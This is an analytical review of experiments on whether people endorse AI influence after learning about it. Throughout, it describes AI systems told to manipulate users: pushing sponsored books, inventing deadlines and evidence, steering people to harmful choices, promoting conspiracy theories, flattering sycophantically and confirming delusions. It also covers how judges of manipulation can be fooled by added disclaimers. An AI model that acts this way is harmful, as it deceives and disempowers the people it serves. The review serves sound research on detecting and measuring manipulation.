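The book experiment by Salvi and colleagues better separates the effect of learning about the influence from the effects of time and of reading the book. People chose between a book and a dollar, learned in a debrief what the experiment was for and which books were sponsored, and then chose again. The whole session took about 11 minutes, and nobody had started reading.

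The experiment had five groups. In the table, the numbers of people who first kept their book follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | First kept their book | Of those, gave it up after the debrief | Change in the share keeping the book (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22% | 133 of 402 | 10 (8%) | −1.2 |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 27% | 122 of 403 | 14 (11%) | −3.2 |
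| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61% | 152 of 404 | 26 (17%) | −5.2 |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 56% | 155 of 400 | 23 (15%) | −5.0 |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to be subtle | 41% | 154 of 403 | 24 (16%) | −5.2 |

The changes in the last column look small partly because most people had no book to give up. Among those who had kept their book, 16% in the three persuasion groups gave it up, compared with 8% in the search group. Only 17 of the 1,296 people who had first taken the dollar switched to the book.

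Even the 16% may understate how people reacted to being steered, because it includes those who had picked an unsponsored book and had little reason to reconsider. In the group with the strongest persuasion, if people who kept their book had chosen sponsored titles as often as everyone else, about 93 of the 152 would have had a sponsored book. If all 26 who changed their minds were among those 93, the figure would be 28%.

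It isn't obvious what the debrief added. People in the labelled group had known from the start that the chatbot would promote some books, but the share who kept their book fell as much as in the other persuasion groups. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the full debrief was more informative than the labels, which is plausible because only 40% of the labelled group reported noticing any bias. But the debrief also presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, and some people may have given up their book because that now seemed the appropriate response.

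Readers who know that a book is sponsored also don't necessarily know how the chatbot promoted it. The tactic most strongly associated with persuasion was adding caveats and warnings to the other books, and the second most strongly associated was describing them in a flat, perfunctory way. So a reader who finds out that her novel was sponsored may still not know how good the other four books on the screen were.

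### Does keeping the book show endorsement?

People who had used the chatbots kept their books at about the same rate as people who had used the search page, and most still kept them after the debrief. Salvi and colleagues think this shows genuine conviction. They argue that people who had only been pressured into accepting books they didn't want would have been quick to take the money.

This is good evidence that people didn't dislike the books, but much weaker evidence that they endorsed the influence, partly because the stakes were low. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet almost everyone in a pilot took $2 instead. The researchers chose $1 because it split people more evenly, so keeping the book shows only that someone valued it at more than $1.

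Participants could also only keep the book or take the dollar, not exchange the book for another one. Someone who now wished she had picked an unsponsored title, but still preferred a book to a dollar, had no way to show it. This seems a more serious limitation for measuring endorsement than the size of the payment.

Inertia is another problem, because people had made the same decision a few minutes earlier and repeating an answer takes less effort than reconsidering it. Researchers could reduce this problem by asking each person, before and after the debrief, for the smallest sum they would accept for the book. A fall from $4 to $2 would show that someone who kept the book both times now valued it less. Researchers could also ask a group that got no debrief the question twice, to see how often people change their answer anyway.

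Among people advised by the worse of the two shopping chatbots, the regret rate was 64% once they knew how their purchases had turned out, while learning about the sponsorship led only 16% of readers to give up a book. Perhaps people care more about whether a product suits them than about how they came to choose it. But the two results are hard to compare, because a shopper who returned an unsuitable television in a role-play lost nothing, whereas a reader who took the dollar lost a book she might have enjoyed. An experiment that gave both kinds of news about the same product would be a fairer test.

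### Learning early or late

Smith and colleagues asked people to rate the advice itself. Even after the debrief, people who had seen live warnings rated it less favourably than those who hadn't on all five questions, by between 0.34 and 0.51 standard deviations. Simply giving everyone the same knowledge should have led to similar ratings, so the results suggest that it matters when someone learns about the influence.

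One possible reason for this is that the warned group knew more. The warnings had highlighted the exact phrases in which the agent used a tactic and explained how each might work on them, while the debrief described the manipulation only in general terms. The warned group had also given harsher ratings before the debrief and may have wanted to be consistent. A difference in the advice is a less likely explanation. The agent had instructions to back off when someone resisted, so if anything, people who had seen the warnings and argued back probably got milder advice.

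The most worrying possibility is that the influence also affected the debrief ratings. People without warnings had moved much further towards the agent's view during the conversation. Someone who comes to share a view tends to find the case for it more accurate and better rounded, even after learning that the person or system making it had an ulterior motive. Learning new facts in a debrief doesn't restore people's original beliefs. If this happened, debrief ratings will be too lenient in the cases where the influence was most effective.

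Researchers could test this by showing the unwarned group a fully annotated transcript at the debrief. If their ratings then matched the warned group's, a lack of information would explain the gap. If they remained more lenient, the influence itself would be the more likely cause, especially if the people whose beliefs had moved furthest were the most lenient.

Asking people whether the debrief changed their minds is a poor way to measure its effect. Warned and unwarned participants reported similar amounts of change but gave different reasons in their written answers. Warned participants more often wrote that the debrief had confirmed a suspicion, while unwarned participants more often wrote that they had learned something new.

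The experience also left both groups with less trust in AI assistants in general after the debrief than at the start of the study. The belief that assistants have their users' best interests at heart fell more in the warned group than in the other. People may therefore rate the advice harshly after a debrief partly because they think less of AI as a whole. A study could check this by also having people rate a harmless assistant before and after they learn about the manipulative one.

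### When time passes

These experiments were too short to show whether people's endorsement changes over time. *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen's talk about research at the UK AI Security Institute, describes a trial that was long enough. For a month, 3,500 people talked to AI systems that varied in how "relationship-seeking" they were, meaning how much they encouraged users to treat them as a social partner, for example by mirroring users' emotions. The researchers set the strength of this trait by adjusting the models' internal activity, and also varied how much contact people had with the systems.

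Over the month, people sought AI companionship more but enjoyed it less. They grew most attached to the moderately relationship-seeking systems. Emotional conversations improved people's mood at the time but brought no lasting psychological or social benefit.

In these results, return visits rose while enjoyment of the conversations fell, so a company's view of its success would depend on which it measured. Neither measures endorsement, because someone might enjoy the conversations less and still be glad of the companionship, or enjoy them a great deal and wish she had never started. Still, the result is a reason not to treat continued use as a sign that people accept what a system is doing to them. Gausen reports the direction of these changes but not their size, and averages can't show whether the people who came back more were the ones who enjoyed it less.

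A companion that a user still has at the end of the month can also influence her view of it, as Nadia's chatbot could if Nadia kept using it. A researcher who wanted the user's considered view might have to ask after a break, but the break would cause problems if the user missed the companion. Gausen reports that these relationships led to distress at separation.

### Why a lasting effect is not endorsement

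Follow-up studies often measure whether an effect has lasted. In *When LLMs Manipulate*, Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) gave 120 people a mixture of neutral and manipulative answers, such as appeals to authority or urgency, and measured the effects again after a day and after a week. After a week, appeals to authority scored 0.61 on a persistence index from 0 to 1, and neutral answers scored 0.32. These figures deserve little weight because the study is small and the index comes from a mathematical model of how influence spreads and fades.

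The model borrows from epidemiology and sorts people into the susceptible, the influenced and the recovered, so it treats influence as an infection and a return to earlier behaviour as a cure. That may be fair for manipulation, but researchers who use conversations with AI to weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories count a lasting change as a success. Researchers can interpret persistence as a sign of harm or benefit only if they have already judged, on other grounds, whether the influence was good.

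Nadia's savings show how persistence and endorsement can vary independently. All four of these endings are possible ten months after the conversation.

| | She accepts the influence | She doesn't accept it |
|---|---|---|
| The money is still in the account | She knows about the commission and the baseless deadline, and thinks the advice was fair enough anyway | She resents the deadline, but it would cost her £250 to leave |
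| She has taken the money out | The roof leaked, but she thinks the chatbot gave reasonable advice | She took it out when she heard about the commission |

A study of persistence can show whether a choice lasted (the rows) but not whether the person accepts the influence behind it (the columns). Choices that last without that acceptance, the top right cell, are probably common in real life, because many of the choices people discuss with chatbots, such as resigning from a job or signing a lease, are hard to reverse and will last even if the person rejects how she came to make them.

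Beliefs can persist for reasons that have even less to do with reflection. Nadia may forget that the idea of locking her savings away came from a chatbot, and so have no reason to ask whether she accepts its source. She may have repeated the idea to her sister and become attached to it by defending it. Or she may still be using the chatbot and hearing the same opinion every month. A belief can also fade without being rejected, because people forget good arguments too.

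Researchers following up on endorsement therefore have to ask about it directly. They would remind people of the conversation, make sure they know the important facts about the influence, and then ask separately about the result ("Would you make the same choice again?") and the process ("Do you accept the way the chatbot led you to it?"). Psychiatric researchers have similarly asked patients later whether they accept their involuntary treatment.

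People should also be able to answer that they haven't thought about it. Many would probably choose that option, and if researchers made them pick a number instead, the answer would be an opinion formed on the spot. If Nadia has never reconsidered her account, she has neither endorsed nor rejected the chatbot's influence, however long she keeps her money there.

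## Do outside observers and the people influenced reach the same verdict?

Nadia may never reconsider her account, but other people can judge the conversation that led her to it. If their verdicts usually matched what users would say on reflection, researchers could read transcripts instead of contacting users again months later. The evidence is indirect because most of it compares a language model's verdicts with thumbs-up ratings or changes in belief, neither of which is endorsement.

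### Users like many of the conversations that a classifier flags

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) made a very large comparison of this kind in *Who's in Charge?*, using conversations with Claude. The first two authors work at Anthropic, which built Claude. The researchers call people disempowered in a situation to the extent that they hold inaccurate beliefs, make value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly looked for the potential for each of these.

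A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. A conversation counts as moderate if the assistant validates a questionable belief, or if the user regularly asks it to settle what is right or wrong or regularly hands over significant decisions. It counts as severe if the assistant confirms a delusion.

Severe cases were rare in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of them. To find out what users thought, the researchers ran the same classifier on more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-ups in conversations flagged as moderate or severe with the share in all the rated conversations, and did the same for conversations with signs that the harm had actually happened.

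| What the classifier found | Share of thumbs-ups, compared with all rated conversations | Does the label depend on how the user reacted? |
|---|---|---|
| Potential for false beliefs | Higher | Mostly no; it depends on what the assistant wrote |
| Potential for value judgements that aren't the user's own | Higher | Partly; it depends on how much the user defers |
| Potential for actions against the user's values | Higher | Partly; it depends on how much the user defers |
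| Signs that the user adopted a false belief | Higher | Yes; agreeing with the assistant is one of the signs |
| Signs of a value judgement that wasn't the user's own | Much lower | Yes; regret is often one of the signs |
| Signs of an action against the user's values | Much lower | Yes; regret is often one of the signs |

The higher ratings for conversations with mere potential for disempowerment are consistent with the classifier's labels. The classifier flags conversations that could disempower the user, and users can be pleased with such conversations. Sharma and colleagues compare this to a visit to the doctor. The doctor controls the prescriptions and shapes how the patient understands her own illness, so the potential for disempowerment is high. Whether it happens depends on whether the doctor does what the patient considers to be in her interest. A patient can therefore be satisfied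 even when an observer is right to see the potential.

The ratings may also reflect who these users are. People who let an assistant make many of their decisions probably trust it, and might give a thumbs-up to most of what it writes. The pattern held within each subject area, so it can't be explained only by people rating conversations about relationships more generously than those about code. But nobody knows how the same people would have rated a reply without the potential for harm, and the sample includes only users who chose to give a rating.

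Still, the researchers' modest conclusion seems right. If users noticed this kind of influence and disliked it, the flagged conversations should have had lower ratings, and they didn't. A developer who looked only at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would get no warning.

### When the label already contains the user's opinion

The much lower ratings in the last two rows of the table match the classifier's verdict, but they are not independent evidence that it was right, because both partly reflect regret that users expressed in the conversation. In many of the cases where users had acted against their values, they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then come back to complain. They wrote that "it wasn't me", or that they should have listened to their own intuition. Someone who has just written that is unlikely to give a thumbs-up. Sharma and colleagues also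 attribute the low ratings to these expressions of regret.

Researchers could avoid the problem by cutting each transcript just before the user reports back. If the classifier still picked out the conversations that users later rated badly, it would be detecting something about the influence itself.

A similar problem affects the high ratings for adopted false beliefs. Remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" counted as signs of adoption, and people who write that tend to be happy with the conversation. Most of these users expressed continued belief and no regret. So the label selects for enthusiasm in this row and for regret in the next two, and the ratings reflect this.

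The timing of the ratings may also matter. Users can regret a message only after they send it and see what happens, whereas someone who now believes that her colleagues are spying on her may never see anything she would count as evidence against it. The low ratings could therefore come largely from people who already knew how things had turned out, like the shoppers whose satisfaction fell when they learned that their television was unsuitable. Because each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a whole conversation, we can't tell whether the user gave it before or after the consequences.

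The result for value judgements is the least reliable. When the researchers tried to check that part of the classifier, they found no genuine cases to test it on, and the classifier found none in the 1.5 million ordinary conversations. Anything it flagged among the rated conversations therefore has no confirmed example to support it.

Even the better-checked labels are so rare that a low rate of false alarms could make many of them wrong. The classifier flagged signs of an adopted false belief in 0.048% of ordinary conversations. If it wrongly flagged just one conversation in 5,000, about 40% of those flags would be mistakes. Sharma and colleagues argue that a classifier prone to false alarms would have flagged many more conversations. That argument rules out a high rate of false alarms, but not a rate of one in 5,000.

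### Would training on approval favour the flagged replies?

If users like conversations that would worry an observer, training on users' ratings might produce more such conversations. Developers often train with a preference model, which predicts which replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested whether such a model favours disempowering replies.

The researchers first had Claude Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations that invited a disempowering reply, for example because the user wanted someone to confirm a claim or tell her what to do. A smaller model, instructed to encourage disempowerment, answered each one ten times. The researchers kept the 360 conversations that drew the most disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 replies to each of these, and Opus labelled every reply as disempowering or not.

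The test itself used best-of-N sampling, in which the preference model scores N replies and the researchers keep the one with the highest score. Suppose half of the possible replies to a prompt are disempowering. A preference model that always scored them lowest would let one through only if all N were disempowering, which has a probability of

0.5^N

or 25% with two replies, about 6% with four and almost zero with 32. A preference model that ignored the matter would let one through half the time, however many replies it scored. The real one, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, behaved much more like the second. As N rose, the share of disempowering replies hardly changed.

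The preference model could still have favoured disempowering replies to some prompts and penalised them for others, and the average would look the same. The researchers also found that Opus had given different labels to replies with no apparent difference between them, and such random mistakes would make a real preference harder to detect. The prompts were artificial and deliberately provocative, so the result may not carry over to ordinary use.

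From the thumbs ratings alone, we would expect the preference model to score disempowering replies clearly higher. The result was weaker, possibly because the model was also trained on honesty and harmlessness and so predicts more than immediate satisfaction. Whatever the reason, the model gives little protection against the behaviour that the classifier was built to find.

### People can find an agent helpful while it leads them to a worse option

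When a study relies on thumbs-ups from real users, nobody knows which choice would have been best for them. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) fixed the best choice in advance. They gave 233 people three scenarios each, either about purchases or about emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Every scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, talked to an AI agent for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

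One group of participants had a neutral agent. A second group's agent had a hidden objective to steer them towards a particular harmful option. A third group's agent had the same hidden objective and a list of psychological tactics. Before the debrief, participants wrote about whether the agent had been helpful and what they thought of it overall.

| | Neutral agent | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and tactics |
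|---|---|---|---|
| **Purchases** | | | |
| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| People who found the agent helpful | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| People who mentioned signs of hidden influence | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| **Emotional problems** | | | |
| Decisions that shifted to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| People who found the agent helpful | 87.2% | 86.5% | 75.6% |
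| People who mentioned signs of hidden influence | 2.6% | 8.1% | 9.8% |

Shifts to a harmful option include switches from one harmful option to another. Even so, the manipulative agents caused far more harm by the researchers' standard, but most people called them helpful.

That standard means different things in the two kinds of scenario. For purchases, the good option met the fictional shopper's requirements and budget. The harmful ones were a product that might not exist, one with expensive features she didn't need, and one with recurring fees. This is close to a judgement about accuracy. For emotional problems, the good option was taking active steps to deal with the situation, and the harmful ones were avoidance, venting and self-blame. The researchers drew on studies of how people cope with stress, but they still decided how someone should handle a quarrel or a bad day at work. A participant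 who thinks venting would have helped isn't making the same kind of mistake as one who chooses a product that might not exist.

The similar helpfulness ratings are also uncertain, because each group had only about 40 people. For emotional problems, ratings of the neutral agent and the one with a hidden objective differed by 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 15 points either way, so the true difference could be zero or sizeable. The only statistically significant difference was between the neutral agent and the one with tactics, in the purchase scenarios.

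People could also have mixed views. In the purchase scenarios, 11 of the 38 people whose agent used tactics mentioned signs of hidden influence, and 30 of the 38 found the agent helpful, so at least three did both. Perhaps they thought the agent was trying to sell them something but still knew a lot about fitness trackers. The researchers didn't ask directly about hidden motives, so others may have had the same suspicion without mentioning it.

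### Spotting manipulation does not tell you how far people moved

Observers can also look for manipulative tactics in the conversation instead of judging the choice. Google DeepMind did this in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each person considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third read information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of persuading them. In half of these conversations the model was also told to use manipulative tactics, and in the other half it was instead told not to deceive people or make things up.

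In the conversations about public policy, another language model checked every reply for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it didn't.

Yet a more than threefold difference in tactics had no significant effect on what the policy participants believed or did. Both versions of the chatbot influenced people more than the cards on three of the four outcomes. On the other topics, the instructions to manipulate strengthened more people's existing leanings about investments and led more people to switch sides about supplements. But they didn't significantly increase the number who switched sides about investments or staked their own bonus money.

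The paper also looks for links between particular tactics and the four outcomes. Eight tactics make 32 possible pairs, so even if there were no real links, one or two pairs would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. An isolated correlation, such as one between guilt and belief change, would therefore mean little without a correction for the number of tests.

An observer who counted tactics would judge the two versions of the chatbot very differently, while one who knew about the hidden goal might object to both. The experiment measured belief change and behaviour but not endorsement, so we can't tell which observer the participants would have agreed with.

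*The Hidden Puppet Master* compares scores for individual conversations with how far each person's belief moved. GPT-4o scored 1,035 people's conversations with a chatbot, using instructions from four earlier systems for judging persuasion, deception or manipulation. The correlation with belief movement was between −0.05 and 0.04 for eight of the nine scores, and 0.14 for the ninth, a rating of overall persuasiveness from 1 to 5.

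Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the belief change itself, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46 for four models. But the models' input also included each person's starting belief, which is informative because someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can't move up much. Their errors were also large. GPT-4o's predictions were typically off by about 20 points, compared with about 22 for predicting the average change for everyone.

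The detectors can still be useful, because a clumsy attempt at manipulation is still manipulation. But an honest argument can also change someone's mind completely, so researchers can't use a count of tactics to estimate how strongly people were influenced, or use belief change to check whether the count was right. A more useful test for endorsement would compare the detectors' scores with people's ratings of the influence after a debrief.

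### Conflicts have another side

When someone asks a chatbot about a quarrel, another person usually also knows what happened and has an opinion about it. Sharma and colleagues cite *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), an experiment on real conflicts between people. Talking to a sycophantic AI, one that flatters users and agrees with them, made people less willing to try to repair the conflict. People may still prefer the agreeable AI, as they did in the study that Stanford summarised.

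Suppose Nadia asks the chatbot whether she is right to be angry that her sister won't help pay for the roof. She doesn't mention that she still owes her sister £2,000. The chatbot tells her that her feelings are valid and her sister is being selfish, and Nadia gives the reply a thumbs-up. Someone who reads the transcript might find the reply kind and reasonable, because they don't know about the debt either. Her sister does know about it, and would see at once what was wrong with the reply.

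This problem is probably common. Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that could have led users to false beliefs, and those beliefs were most often about what someone else was thinking or feeling, such as a claim that a partner is clearly a narcissist. Neither the user nor a reader of the transcript can check such a claim, though the reader can see that the assistant was overconfident.

Researchers studying endorsement could ask both the user and her sister for their accounts of the conflict, then have strangers judge the chatbot's advice, some after reading only the user's account and some after reading both. If the two groups' verdicts differed a lot, transcripts alone would be a poor basis for judging advice about relationships. The researchers could then show the sister's account to the user and ask whether she still accepts what the chatbot told her. The sister's verdict would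 be useful too, but she has a stake in the argument and might object to good advice because it didn't favour her.

### How far do observers agree?

Before attributing a disagreement to users or observers, researchers need to know whether two observers would reach the same verdict. When two of Smith and colleagues' researchers labelled manipulative tactics, their agreement was moderate at best, and a language model's labels hardly matched theirs. Sharma and colleagues report much closer agreement between a person and a model. The person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, including the three kinds of potential and emotional attachment to the assistant. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level for 74% of the 350 ratings and came within one level for 96%.

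Being within one level is easy on a four-level scale. Two raters who picked levels at random would manage it 62.5% of the time and match exactly 25% of the time. The model did far better than that, but how much better depends on how often each level came up, because

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the person and the model had both used all four levels equally often, chance agreement would be 0.25 and kappa would be 0.66. If both had used "none" 70% of the time and each of the other levels 10%, chance agreement would be 0.52 and kappa would be only 0.46, no better than the agreement between Smith and colleagues' two researchers.

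The tasks also differed. Smith and colleagues asked for a label for the tactic in a single reply, whereas Opus rated a pattern across a whole conversation. Such a pattern can be easy to spot, as when a user calls the assistant "Master" for a hundred messages. The check also included extra conversations that an earlier version of the classifier had rated severe, and these clear cases are probably easier to agree on than ordinary ones.

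Because only one person did the rating, we don't know how often a second person would have agreed with the first. The model is doing about as well as a human observer could if two people would agree 75% of the time, but it is making many avoidable mistakes if they would agree 95% of the time. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes a broader check, in which the team compared its model judge with 5,401 annotations from crowd-workers and with others from experts and team members. The team then counted tactics only in the policy conversations, because it had tested the judge only on that topic. Other researchers should also limit their counts to topics they have tested, since a judge that recognises false urgency in a political argument may miss it in a sales pitch.

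Average agreement can also hide a weakness that a developer could exploit. In their preference-model test, Sharma and colleagues found cases where Opus treated identical advice differently just because one reply added something like "but you know best". Such a disclaimer might sometimes help a user make up her own mind, but if Nadia's chatbot added "it's your decision, of course" after inventing the Friday deadline, the deadline would still be false. Human observers may make the same mistake, which is a reason to test them with pairs of transcripts that differ only in such phrases.

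Claude's verdicts on Claude may also contain errors that similar models share. Having a few people and a model from another developer rate the same conversations would show how serious the problem is.

### Who knows more?

An observer who objects to influence that the user accepts may see something the user can't. The clearest examples are the conversations in which Claude told users that strangers or relatives were conspiring against them, and treated technical glitches as proof. Users asked for confirmation, got it, and took each answer as further evidence. An outsider who reads the whole exchange can see that Claude was mostly repeating the users' own suspicions, but the users probably felt that someone was finally taking them seriously.

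But the observer may also lack context that the user has. For example, the classifier might flag a conversation because a man asked an assistant to write an entire message ending a relationship, then sent it unchanged. The transcript doesn't show that he had decided weeks earlier, had talked it over with two friends, and finds it hard to write in his second language. He made the decision himself and used the assistant only for the wording. Sharma and colleagues allow for such cases when they say that deferring to someone isn't necessarily a problem, and that their results could reflect a robust human desire to defer.

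Some kinds of context help outside observers more than others. *The Hidden Puppet Master* found that giving language models people's demographic details and personality scores didn't consistently improve the models' predictions of belief change. For the man's observer, a profile of him would be less useful than an account of what he wanted, what he already knew and what he had decided before the conversation began.

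Either the observers or the person influenced can be better informed, and who knows more can change within a single case. On the first evening, neither Nadia nor the three readers of her transcript know about the commission. After the debrief, Nadia knows about it but the readers still don't.

Researchers can find out which explanation applies by telling the user what worried the observer, and telling the observer what the user had wanted and why. If the user then changes her mind, she was probably missing something, whereas if the observer does, the transcript probably left out something important. To check that people aren't just giving way to disagreement, researchers should tell a comparison group only that the other side disagreed.

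Presenting an observer's objections to the people influenced works badly when their beliefs give them a reason to dismiss every objection. Someone who thinks she is the target of a conspiracy may treat the observer's doubts as part of it. Her refusal to change her mind would not show that the observer had missed something.

In other cases, both sides have the same facts and still disagree. Nadia and a reader might both know about the commission, the invented deadline and the compliments. The reader might think that any invented deadline makes the influence unacceptable, while Nadia might accept it as normal sales talk. More information won't settle that, because they disagree about how much honesty to demand from a chatbot that gives financial advice.

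## Do people endorse the influence that leaves them with accurate beliefs?

Nadia and the reader can disagree about the invented deadline while agreeing on the facts. But many of the beliefs that people take away from a chatbot are either true or false. People might accept the influence that leads them to true beliefs and resent the influence that leads them to false ones. If so, researchers could learn most of what they want to know from a fact-check.

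Measures of accuracy and endorsement can disagree even in principle, because a fact-check tests only the belief, not how the person came to hold it. Suppose a chatbot instructed to sell roof repairs tells Nadia that nine in ten roofs like hers leak within a year. It made up the figure, but a cracked tile in her roof will let in water by winter. She now correctly believes that her roof will leak, but she could still resent the lie that convinced her. Or suppose an honest chatbot tells her that an account pays 4.5%, shows her the bank's page and suggests that she confirm the rate. The bank cut the rate that morning and hasn't updated the page. Her belief is false, but she would probably accept how she came to hold it.

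A person can't stand by a belief once she knows it is false. So people who know the facts should usually endorse the accurate beliefs that influence left them with and reject the false ones, but they might endorse or reject the process in either case. Experiments can show whether people's judgements also follow accuracy when nobody has told them the facts.

### Ratings of an AI that misleads

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant to an AI that argued for or against the theory. In three of the experiments, both AIs were allowed to invent evidence. A separate model with web access judged 91% of the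 theories false and only 2% true, so people who moved towards their theory nearly always moved away from the truth.

The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o with almost no safeguards left. The belief levels below are approximate.

| | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the conversation | 55 | 55 |
| Belief after the conversation | 68 | 43 |
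| Belief after the debrief | 49 | Not measured |
| Strength of the AI's arguments (1 to 5) | 4.11 | 3.84 |
| New information (1 to 10) | 6.15 | 5.14 |
| Collaborative rather than adversarial (−2 to 2) | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| Bias (−2 to 2) | 0.14 | 0.19 |
| Rise in trust in AI (seven-point scale) | 0.52 | 0.37 |

People found the arguments of the AI that misled them stronger, more informative and more collaborative, by between 0.33 and 0.42 standard deviations, and saw no more bias in it. Their trust in AI also rose slightly more. A second experiment with the ordinary GPT-4o gave similar results, although the difference in trust fell just short of statistical significance.

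One sentence in the paper reports the reverse, that participants across all four experiments combined gave higher ratings and more trust to the AI that argued against the theories. The labels for the two AIs may be swapped, because this result contradicts the paper's abstract and the difference in trust, 0.09 standard deviations, is the same size as the one that favoured the misleading AI in the first two experiments.

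The misleading AI had a social advantage because people had chosen theories they found partly credible, and it encouraged their suspicions while the other AI contradicted them. The ratings may therefore show that people like agreement, rather than that they can't detect falsehood. Researchers could separate these explanations by adding true claims that people half doubt, so that the agreeable AI would sometimes be the accurate one.

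People gave all these ratings before the debrief, so they are approval ratings. Afterwards, people in the misled group read that the AI might have used false information. They then talked to a second AI, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted the false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points, to about 6 points below its original level. One participant's belief that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 during the first conversation and fell to 10 after the second.

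That 10 shouldn't be treated as the participant's own considered view, because a second AI had just spent a conversation arguing against the theory. Belief fell below its starting level, which suggests that the second AI persuaded people as well as undoing the earlier effect. Nobody asked participants to rate the first AI again or say whether they accepted what it had done. Most would presumably have objected to the lies, but the experiment measured only whether they still believed them.

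In the fourth experiment, people in both groups had the corrective conversation. It reversed the effect of the AI that had argued for the theories and preserved the effect of the one that had argued against them. Accurate beliefs therefore lasted after the arguments behind them were checked. This is encouraging, but we would expect an AI instructed to correct falsehoods to leave accurate beliefs alone. In a stricter test, people would learn only that the first AI had instructions to persuade them and permission to lie, and would then reconsider without another AI's help.

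That experiment also measured what people were willing to say in public. Before and after the conversation, they wrote a social media post about their theory and rated how likely they were to share it. When the AI argued against the theory, the share who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22. When Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro or Grok 4 argued for the theory, belief rose by 16 to 23 points. But the share who would post in support rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly argued against the theories regardless of its instructions.

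People may hesitate to commit to a false belief they have just picked up from a chatbot, which would suggest that they endorse it less than their private ratings imply. Or they may be embarrassed to share a conspiracy theory even when they are convinced of it. Embarrassment must be at least part of the explanation, because people whose beliefs hadn't moved in the AI's direction showed the same difference in posting.

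### Changing false beliefs with evidence

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) studied people who already believed a conspiracy theory, with an average confidence of about 81 out of 100. After a conversation with an AI that presented evidence against it, belief fell by 10.9 points in the first study and 14.6 in the second. Among people in the second study who instead talked to the AI about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, it fell by only 1.4 points.

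The order of the questions could explain part of these falls. People normally described their evidence for the theory before first rating their belief in it. If describing the evidence temporarily raised their confidence, some of the later fall would have happened without the AI. To test this, the researchers had one group rate their belief first. That group's belief started at 82.5, compared with 80.5 in the usual order, and fell by 10.3 points. Question order therefore doesn't explain most of the change, but it could explain a small part, because the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points.

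The usual statement of the theory included the evidence people had cited, so someone who conceded that a photograph was misleading could have rated the statement lower while still thinking that the moon landing was fake. Another group rated a statement that left out the evidence. Their belief fell by 13.3 points, so they became less confident in the theory itself, not just in the evidence for it.

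The researchers varied what people knew about the influence but didn't measure whether they endorsed it. They told one group beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and belief still fell by 9.1 points, not clearly less than usual. If an influence works even when people know its purpose, they have one less reason to resent it later. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, however, live warnings greatly weakened a manipulative agent's influence, although these warnings revealed its tactics as well as its purpose.

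Most people whose belief had fallen said that tailored facts and logic had persuaded them. This fits the experiment, in which belief fell by only 3.8 points when the AI was instructed to avoid evidence and reasoning. But they were answering a question about what they had found persuasive, which invited praise. Even so, 22% of those whose belief fell by 20 points or less criticised the AI, compared with 6% of those whose belief fell further. Perhaps people who changed their minds more were happier with how it happened, or perhaps people who disliked the AI's approach were harder to persuade.

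Accurate influence can also work on people who don't welcome it. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans each discussed an economic misconception they held with ChatGPT. Some first read a message claiming that the model was biased against their political party. They trusted it less and were less willing to use AI, but the conversation still corrected their misconceptions 72% as much as it did in a neutral group. A fact-check of people's beliefs would show improvement in both groups, but not the difference in how they felt about the source.

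### Accurate claims don't guarantee accurate beliefs

Researchers can fact-check both what an AI writes and what people end up believing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) checked 466,769 claims that 19 models made in experiments with almost 77,000 people on 707 political issues. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Where these methods made the models more persuasive, they also made their claims less accurate.

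The pattern should concern developers who reward persuasion, but it doesn't show that people's opinions became less accurate, since many political opinions can't be checked against a fact. The accuracy of the claims is better understood as evidence about how people were persuaded. A voter who learns that a chatbot gave her false statistics has a reason to object to its influence, even if she keeps her new opinion. The result also compares methods of making models persuasive, so it doesn't show whether the people whose opinions changed the most had read the most false claims.

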